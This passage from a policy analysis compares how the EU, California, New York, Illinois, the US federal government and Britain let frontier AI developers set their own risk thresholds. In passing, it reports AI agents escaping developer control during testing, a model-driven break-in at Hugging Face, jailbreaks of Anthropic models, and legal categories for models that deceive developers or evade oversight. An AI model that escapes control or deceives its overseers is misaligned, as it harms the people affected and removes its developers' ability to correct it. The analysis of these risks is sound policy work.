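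In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, linked the Office's work to that summer's hacking incidents. She said the Office had asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the Office wrote to the two companies after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen's description closely matches the first set of August requests, so this was probably not a second round of requests.

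Arab48 reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing the companies' replies and that the requests did not imply any violation. As far as public reports up to early December show, the Commission had not yet fined a frontier developer, ordered an evaluation or required anyone to change a risk tier.

This caution fits the Office's stated approach. The European Commission describes technical discussions with developers as a "first tool of choice", and said before August that this would not change when its powers took effect. Discussion may help the Office understand complicated safety decisions before it challenges them. But outsiders can't tell whether private talks have made a company tighten a criterion or only explain it better.

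### Models that stay inside the company

The incidents also exposed a gap in the Act, which generally does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The legal analyst Huijts argues that accidents in controlled tests may therefore fall outside it. The model behind the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to such cases.

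Several points support the Commission's position. Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building a model that will cross the compute threshold, and the Code calls for lighter tests throughout development. A model that a company uses internally can also count as being on the market if that use is essential to a service the company sells.

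These provisions suit models intended for customers better than models kept inside the company. If OpenAI used GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it shelved in autumn 2026, only for its own research, the company might never have to send the AI Office a Model Report on it. Yet employees or other AI systems could use the model every day, and it could escape a test environment or help build a more dangerous successor.

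The second draft of the Code would have required signatories to assess a model and document the evidence before deploying it "internally or externally". The final version requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market, and at other times only if the lighter tests or later events trigger one. A developer that uses its most capable model only internally may therefore do the full assessment late or never.

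### The Digital Omnibus delayed other rules

In July 2026, the EU postponed part of the AI Act through a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The delay applies to high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use, for example in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that the delay did not change the rules for frontier models.

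The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the new dates:

| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in sensitive uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The main reason was that the supporting documents were late. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to comply, and the Commission had missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. Companies would have had to redesign products and pay for assessments before knowing what the assessors would expect.

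The rules for frontier models also lacked finished standards, but the EU used the Code of Practice as a stopgap and let the duties begin on time. The missing standards were therefore a reason to help companies comply, but they didn't force a delay. A code for high-risk systems would have been harder to write, because those systems range from exam software to surgical robots and come from many more companies.

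One criticism of the 16-month delay is that it may let some systems escape the rules permanently. The Act as adopted in 2024 exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The Commission's Omnibus proposal postponed this cut-off along with the start dates. With that change, a company that launches a CV-screening tool in November 2027 can keep selling it under the old conditions, while a competitor that launches the same tool a month later has to comply in full.

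The proposal also said that once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. A company that sold one copy before the deadline could therefore sell thousands of exempt copies after it.

The effect of the delay could last for years. Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies launch 100 high-risk systems a month and each year significantly redesign a fifth of the exempt systems that remain. The 16-month delay would add 1,600 exempt systems, and about 520 of them would still be outside the rules five years after the new start date.

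Several limits on the exemption qualify this criticism. Companies often update AI products, and a significant redesign ends the exemption. Under the 2024 text, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities had to comply by 2 August 2030 even without a redesign. The Act's outright bans apply to old systems too, as do data protection and anti-discrimination laws. The exemption matters most for private-sector products that sell well without much redesign.

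The exemption gives companies a reason to avoid redesigning the tools it covers. A large improvement to an exempt hiring tool may bring the whole tool under the Act, while a small one may not, so a company may keep an older, less accurate design longer.

The EU avoided this problem with frontier models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. Their developers also got extra time, but it ends on 2 August 2027, whether or not they change their models.

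## What did California, New York and Illinois leave to developers?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, but the developers still decide how dangerous a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or other "critical harm". Governor Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, contains no such prohibition.

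### What disappeared between SB 1047 and SB 53

The phrase "unreasonable risk" would have let a court overrule a developer's judgement, even though it set no numerical threshold. If California's attorney general had thought a release too dangerous, a judge could have considered how likely the harm was and how much safeguards would have cost. Developers could fairly object that they might not learn which risks were unreasonable until someone sued them.

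Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists other SB 1047 requirements that SB 53 dropped: the ability to shut a model down completely, safety protocols before training begins, and yearly outside audits. SB 1047 also tied fines to the cost of the computing power used to train a model, at up to 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A developer that spent $200 million on computing power for a model could have faced a first fine of $20 million. Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million per violation.

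In his veto message, Newsom asked for rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading, and he convened the group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. A California Legislature analysis says SB 53 implements that report's recommendations, and calls its approach "very light-touch". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry, though both explanations could be true.

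The power to update the law also shrank. Earlier drafts of SB 53 allowed the attorney general to change the definitions of the models and developers it covers. Under the final version, the Department of Technology must review those definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year thereafter, and recommend changes to the legislature, which would have to pass a new law to adopt them. Neither the drafts nor the final law assigned anyone to review how much risk developers accept, so the department does not have to consider whether a developer's thresholds are too lax.

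### What a framework must say about thresholds

The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Only a "large frontier developer", with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, has to publish a framework. A smaller company that trains an equally powerful model must publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents, but does not have to set thresholds.

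According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe how the developer approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for identifying whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". These thresholds may have several tiers. The framework must also describe how the developer applies safeguards based on the results and how, before releasing a model, it reviews whether those safeguards are adequate.

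The legislature did decide how large a harm counts as catastrophic: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

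An attack that killed 200 people would be large enough for California's definition but too small for OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

The law's only standard for likelihood, however, is that the risk must be "foreseeable and material". One developer could treat a 1% annual chance as material, while another might set the threshold at 10%.

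California's law covers models kept inside a company more clearly than the EU's AI Act does. A developer's framework must address the decision to use a model "extensively internally" and the risk that the model will get around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. If OpenAI assesses the risk of using the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for its own research, the Office should receive a summary, but the public may not see it because the law exempts these summaries from public records requests.

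### A lax developer that keeps its word

The attorney general can seek a fine if a large developer:

- fails to publish or send a required document
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its own framework.

Nothing on this list requires the framework to be good enough. Suppose a developer's only threshold for cyberattacks is the ability to shut down a whole country's power grid without human help. It promises strong safeguards for models that reach this threshold and none for the rest. In tests, its new model breaks into 30 of 40 simulated hospital networks but fails to shut down the grid. The developer releases the model without extra safeguards and truthfully summarises the tests in the transparency report that the law requires at release.

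An attack on real hospitals could injure more than 50 people, so this may well be a catastrophic risk under the law. But the developer has published a framework, followed it and told the truth.

The attorney general could argue that the framework does not comply with the law, because a threshold that leaves out hospitals cannot identify the capabilities the law describes. The developer would reply that the law requires it to describe its approach, and that it has done so. The attorney general would have a better case if the developer had also claimed that the model posed no catastrophic risk, since that claim could be misleading. But the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a developer could avoid the problem by simply publishing the hospital results.

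Suppose a more careful developer promises safeguards that block 99% of hacking requests, but they block only 97%. Its model is much safer than the first developer's, but it has broken its own framework and could have to pay up to $1 million. The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise less. Fear of bad publicity discourages this, since developers have to publish their thresholds, and journalists, customers and rivals can read them.

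SB 53 protects whistleblowers who work on these risks if they report that the public faces a "specific and substantial danger", even if the company has broken no rule. An employee of the lax developer could safely tell the attorney general about the hospitals, but SB 53 would not give the attorney general power to stop the release.

The careful developer could also weaken its promise. After a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. It could apparently lower the target to 95%, release the model the same day and publish the change four weeks later. The transparency report would make this harder to hide, because it must summarise the developer's risk assessments under the framework. The EU's Code allows only five business days to report such changes, but doesn't require companies to publish them.

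### The lawsuit against OpenAI

Other laws may apply to conduct that SB 53 permits. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, using laws much older than SB 53. He alleges that the company tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists the legal grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

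SB 53's definitions of a "critical safety incident" are a poor match for the break-in, and OpenAI could argue that it met none of them. Most require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and catastrophic risk materially increases. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

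The lawsuit concerns whether a developer's precautions were good enough, a question SB 53 leaves open. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", given the flawed testing environment. If a court agrees, other developers will have some idea of the minimum precautions they need when testing such models.

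These are still allegations, and OpenAI has said that it has strengthened its safeguards. A ruling would come long after the break-in and depend on the facts of the case. Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court order to change how OpenAI tests models could matter much more.

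### Will disclosure produce the evidence for later rules?

The best defence of SB 53 is that disclosure makes a future public threshold easier to set. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, calls the law "a critical first step" and says it should not be the last. The report's approach depends on the state both collecting and checking what developers disclose.

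They also count the frameworks' level of detail among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. The law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover but doesn't specify how much a developer must write about each. A promise to apply "safeguards proportionate to the risk" would be almost impossible to enforce. If a developer promised to delay any model that broke into more than ten of 40 test networks, the attorney general would need only the score to prove a violation. But the specific promise carries a legal risk that the vague one avoids, so companies are unlikely to provide such detail unless the state requires it.

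Checking developers' compliance is even harder. SB 53 gives the state summaries, incident reports and whistleblower tips, but no right to test a model or inspect a company routinely. The attorney general can subpoena documents in an investigation, as Bonta did with OpenAI in September, but first needs a reason to investigate. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues concede that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

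Even honest disclosures may be hard to compare. If one developer reports how many hospital networks its model broke into and another reports how many browser flaws its model exploited, nobody can tell which model is more dangerous. SB 53 doesn't require a common test, but regulators can see from the disclosures what developers chose to measure, which may help them design one later.

The Carnegie report comes from people who know the subject well but have close ties to the policy. One, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the 2025 California report that first set out this approach and has since joined Anthropic. Another now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

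Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours stronger AI regulation, objects that SB 53 does not require a developer to reduce a catastrophic risk even after finding one. If a developer learns after release that its model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, that discovery alone isn't a critical safety incident, because nobody has used the model that way yet. The law requires the developer to act only if the developer's own framework requires it.

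The group adds that a developer could openly state that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant, and could drop any commitment by publishing an updated policy. The group was arguing against copying SB 53 into federal law, so it had reason to emphasize the gaps. The text of the law supports both points, although a developer that drops a commitment must publish a reason.

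The group also calls SB 53 "a good first step", so it mainly disagrees with the Carnegie writers about what should happen while the state gathers evidence. Disclosure could show in 2026 that a model is dangerous and help to produce a good rule in 2028, but without a duty to mitigate, the developer could lawfully keep selling the model in the meantime.

### Did New York keep its ban on unreasonable risk?

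New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, began as a stricter law. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 had much in common with SB 1047:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
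| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of computing power | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine for later violations | 30% of the cost of computing power | $30 million | $1 million |

Under that version, the developer in the hospital example would have had to defend both its paperwork and its decision to release the model. New York would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable, but the developer could not have won just by pointing to its own threshold.

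Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and the legislature passed those changes in 2026. The amendments probably removed the ban on unreasonable risk. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the amended act with SB 53 among laws that "generally require developers to assess and disclose" how they manage risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as "substantially harmonized", which would be odd if New York still banned releases that California allowed.

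Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the RAISE Act for requiring reasonable safeguards, but it was describing the version before the amendments. If the amendments removed the ban on risky releases, then New York and California both considered letting courts judge the risk of a release but left that judgement to developers.

### What does an Illinois auditor audit against?

Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other two states. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers do not need a framework or an audit under it until 2028.

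The auditor checks compliance, and much of what a developer must comply with is its own framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises the bill as requiring large developers to create, publish and implement a framework covering catastrophic risks, safeguards, cybersecurity and internal use. The bill also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results, but the summary mentions no state limit on acceptable risk.

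An auditor of the lax developer would probably confirm that it had tested the model, that the model could not shut down the grid, and that the developer had followed its framework, so the developer would pass. An auditor of the careful developer might find that its safeguards blocked 97% of hacking requests instead of the promised 99%. Illinois's audits therefore make it harder for developers to break a promise unnoticed, but don't require them to strengthen a weak one.

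In a financial audit, by contrast, the accountant compares a company's books with accounting standards that the company did not write. An AI auditor could similarly compare a company's practices with a common threshold if a public body set one. Until then, a clean audit mainly shows that a company did what it said it would, and readers still need to look at the threshold before they treat the result as reassuring.

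The audits should still help regulators who later want to set thresholds, because independent checks of the developers' figures will give them better evidence of which safeguards work. Auditors could also reveal that two companies use the same word for very different tests. But the first audits will come too late to inform decisions about models released in 2026 or 2027.

### California regulates the auditors

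In September 2026, California adopted two laws on who may conduct AI audits, but neither requires developers to be audited. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes a compulsory registry under Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) and a voluntary higher tier under Senate Bill 813 (SB 813).

From 2029, only registered auditors may assess the internal controls a developer needs to comply with state law. They may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that could affect their judgement. They also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the developer within the past 12 months. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Under SB 813, the state can also give its own credential to "independent verification organizations", which assess AI models and systems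 for safety and risk.

An audit of compliance with SB 53 would have the same weakness as one in Illinois, because state law requires developers to follow a framework that they wrote themselves. The new laws could even help a lax developer, since an audit under one of them can help to reduce legal liability for harm caused by AI, according to Mondaq. If the hospital-hacking model led to a real attack, its developer might use a clean audit in its defence. The audit's value as a defence would depend on what the auditor examined, and a court may care more about the missing safeguards than about the framework.

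Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year. The order also convened four outside experts to advise on strengthening the state's AI safety laws. In *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, Kuang (2026) contrasts the order with Newsom's veto of tougher rules two years earlier.

The resulting recommendations, released in November, would take part of the decision away from developers. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the "state, not companies themselves, should set baseline standards". The recommendations would also require independent testing throughout training and release, and let the state order an emergency shutdown.

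UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing the Anadolu news agency, reports that licensed verification organisations would turn the state's standards into testing procedures. How much this changes will depend on how precise the standards are. If California said only that a model must not give "significant help" with cyberattacks, a private organisation would have to decide whether breaking into 30 of 40 hospital networks counted as significant help. The developer would no longer judge its own model, but the state would still not have set the threshold.

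The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature acts on them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that legislators can introduce new bills when they return on 7 December. Newsom leaves office in January, so the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign or veto them.

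## Who decides when government testing before release is voluntary?

If government testing is voluntary, the developer legally decides whether officials can test a model before release. Its freedom to refuse depends on what else the government can do to it. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could force a model offline. Britain has expert testers but no comparable power over the American companies that build most frontier models.

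### The order Trump nearly abandoned

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company first gave it only to selected partners so they could strengthen their defences. The White House drafted an executive order on testing such models, but in May President Trump called off the signing. He said he didn't want the federal government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

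President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The main change from a draft leaked on 22 May was a shorter government review period, cut from 90 days to 30 after industry representatives argued that the longer period would delay products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The rest was nearly identical to the draft, as Pompilio (2026) noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*.

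*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary testing framework with developers. The measurement process had to include a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets that threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency.

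Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer can help choose. This period ends when the first partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does.

Only developers can request a determination under the order, so a hospital worried about a new model can't. The government can't test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it, and a developer that declines faces no penalty under the order. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model.

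The threshold determines only which models the government would like to test. A developer could cooperate, learn that its model was well above the threshold, and release it on schedule without breaching the order. The threshold also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking would fall below it even if it could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent.

Section 5(a), however, preserves all the powers that agencies already have under other laws. One agency used such a power ten days later.

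### How export controls took two models offline

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Fable 5 was the public version of the more powerful Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers rather than try to sort customers by nationality.

Amazon executives and NSA reviewers had raised concerns about possible jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Anthropic thought the order was a misunderstanding. It objected that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities (*Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, 2026). It warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases.

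Commerce lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June, it dropped the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to a later report by Fortune (2026). Other developers couldn't tell from that explanation how resistant to jailbreaks their models had to be.

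The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the order as an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce confidentially tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreign nationals in general. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

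The main difficulty is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Giving controlled source code to a foreign national in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But a Fable user only sends prompts and gets answers, and never receives the model's code or weights (the numbers it learned in training). The Commerce Department had also previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

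Commerce could reply that a foreign company might copy the model's abilities by training its own model on huge numbers of the original model's answers, a process called distillation. That argument fits poorly with how the rules treat ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet sharing the program with a foreign national in the United States does not count as exporting the source code.

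In May 2025, the Trump administration also rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the export-control list and given the government a firmer basis for acting.

The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in federal court on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the court had little time to rule before the models became available again.

### Is this licensing in practice?

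OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it began with a limited preview at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" when he announced it. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events together created a licensing regime, though it accepts that no single step did. In its view, the order against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, so OpenAI's agreement two weeks later was voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes a similar argument from the right. Its author had predicted when Trump signed the order that it would create an involuntary approval system.

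The table compares an ordinary licence with the order and with what happened that summer.

| | Ordinary licence | Executive Order 14409 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer ask first? | Yes | No | OpenAI showed the government its plans and limited the launch at its request |
| What is the standard? | Usually published | Classified, and only for which models to test | No published standard for release |
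| Who decides on release? | The licensing agency | The developer | The administration cleared GPT-5.6, and Commerce restricted Anthropic's models |
| What if the developer goes ahead anyway? | It breaks the law | Nothing under the order | It risks an order like Anthropic's |
| Can it appeal? | Usually | The order creates no enforceable rights | It could challenge an export order in court |

It is hard to know how much the threat influenced OpenAI. OpenAI waited 12 days for clearance to release GPT-5.6, and the restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days. A developer that cares only about lost days, and thinks cooperating removes any risk of a ban, should accept a 12-day wait only if it thinks the chance of an 18-day ban is above two-thirds if it refused. But on 26 June nobody outside the government knew how long the Anthropic order would last. If OpenAI had feared a 120-day ban, any chance above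 10% would have justified the wait. Unlike a delayed launch, a ban also disrupts customers who already rely on the model.

The order itself could not create a licensing system. Just Security points out that the order invokes no statute, and argues that courts would immediately block any permit system without a plausible statutory basis. A developer that sued might therefore win, but it would lose sales in the meantime and could damage its relationship with the government, which is also a customer. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department over its attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk".

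Calling the system "licensing" therefore overstates how formal it is. The executive gained discretion, which in some ways leaves developers worse off than licensing would, because an applicant for a licence can usually read the standard, learn the reasons for a refusal and appeal. The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could use its discretion to favour political allies or companies in which the president's family has invested. It does not claim that this has happened, and it accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate.

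### The case for a secret framework

The administration met the 60-day deadline for its AI framework at the start of August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The White House planned to discuss the framework with industry partners on 4 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

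Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra because Altman said so, calling the process "productive". OpenAI published its own rating of Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, but the public can't tell whether the NSA agreed.

The White House argues that some tests may contain classified information. A hacking benchmark could reveal which weaknesses American intelligence agencies know about or want to exploit. Publishing the test might also help a developer train its model to score just below the threshold.

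A Semafor column offers a different defence, that "there isn't a ball to hide yet". It compares AI with aviation in the 1920s, when safety rules were decades from maturity. On this view, nobody knows how to certify a model as safe, so the framework's real use is to give the government early warning of new capabilities. The column concedes that the comparison with medicines and cars is unflattering, since regulators do not use secret methods to approve those.

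These defences are only partly consistent. Officials without a settled method could publish a rough one and admit its limits, though they would have something to hide if the method were worth classifying. The framework may contain both sensitive tests and very rough judgements about the results, but that wouldn't explain why the government also withholds the unclassified parts. A White House spokesperson said of unclassified material, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". De Mooy observed that export controls have long combined published thresholds with secret methods.

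Secrecy also favours the companies that have seen the rules. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large developers got a preview of the framework, while open-source developers were largely left out. OpenAI can plan a release around the review, but a small company may not know whether its model is near the threshold or what it would be agreeing to if it asked.

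### The lawsuit and the White House Accord

In September, the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for information about what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Law360, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). The group wants the terms of participation, the names of the participants, the rules on access to models and any contracts. The defendants are the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the White House cybersecurity and science offices (TechRadar, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

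Even if the group wins its whole case, the threshold will probably stay secret, because the group is seeking only unclassified records and the NSA is not among the four defendants. The group could still learn what legal authority the government relies on and whether a company that joins can leave.

Protect Democracy asked for disclosure by 30 September. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October.

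Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press and other outlets reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". An external auditor could find failures that a company would rather not report. But none of the reported terms sets a limit on risk, so an auditor may have to rely on the company's own thresholds, as in Illinois.

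Congress had not taken over the decision by late November. A bill to let the Homeland Security Department shut down dangerous AI systems was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The US counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The US government's influence over developers does not come from the size of its civilian testing centre.

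### Britain's missing law

Britain has better-funded testers but no frontier AI law. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, the new government said it would seek appropriate legislation. Its AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one.

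Without such a law, the AI Security Institute (AISI) can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to compel access and relies on frontier developers' goodwill. They also credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and bringing talented engineers into government.

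A voluntary arrangement can work well while both sides benefit. AISI gets early access, and the developer gets expert testing and can tell customers that an outsider has examined the model. A legal right of access might make companies less willing to share more than the law requires. But without such a right, AISI cannot require access if a company changes its mind.

### Why did Anthropic withhold Mythos 5.1?

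Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, says that Anthropic did not give the model to the UK's AISI beforehand, although it gave access to similar American organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch.

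Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the report, says the company declined to comment. Anthropic had earlier said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad as quickly as possible. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but nobody has confirmed this. OpenAI had let AISI test Astra before its release that same month, so not all American developers had stopped cooperating.

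The suspicion became more plausible three weeks later. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays Politico's report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior US official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Astra, unless American officials had tested Astra first.

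The September request makes it harder to say who decided about Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic acted alone, a private company decided whether the British government could examine a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. If it acted at Washington's request, a foreign government had a large part in that decision. In either case, British law gave AISI no right to examine the model.

*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that the White House had reversed its block on British testing by 11 October. OpenAI later said that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. Cooperation had resumed, but AISI still depended on decisions made in the United States.

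### What can AISI do with a bad result?

AISI published its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the model took over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. Testers had switched off its safeguards, and the network had no human defenders, so the result does not show that the public version could do the same to a real company.

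The result was alarming enough for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to tell organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The advice went to potential victims because AISI has no threshold above which a developer must delay a model. OpenAI said it had released the model with stricter safeguards against dangerous cyber requests, and the company itself decided whether they were good enough.

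In October, the British government promised AISI an extra £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money can pay for harder tests and more staff, but it won't give AISI a right to access new models before release.

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement to keep AI under human control. 10 Downing Street's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with evaluation. AISI will also publish proposed international standards for discussion. Burnham hopes that G20 countries will sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. Britain has left the question of who decides to a later process, as the ministers in Seoul did in 2024.

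### Two kinds of voluntary testing

Both governments rely on voluntary testing, but their positions are very different.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to submit a model | None | None |
| Government threshold | A classified one for which models to test | None that a developer must meet |
| Pressure on a developer that refuses | Export controls, on doubtful legal grounds | Mostly publicity and persuasion |
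| What the public can see | Neither the framework nor, usually, the results | Some of AISI's methods and results |

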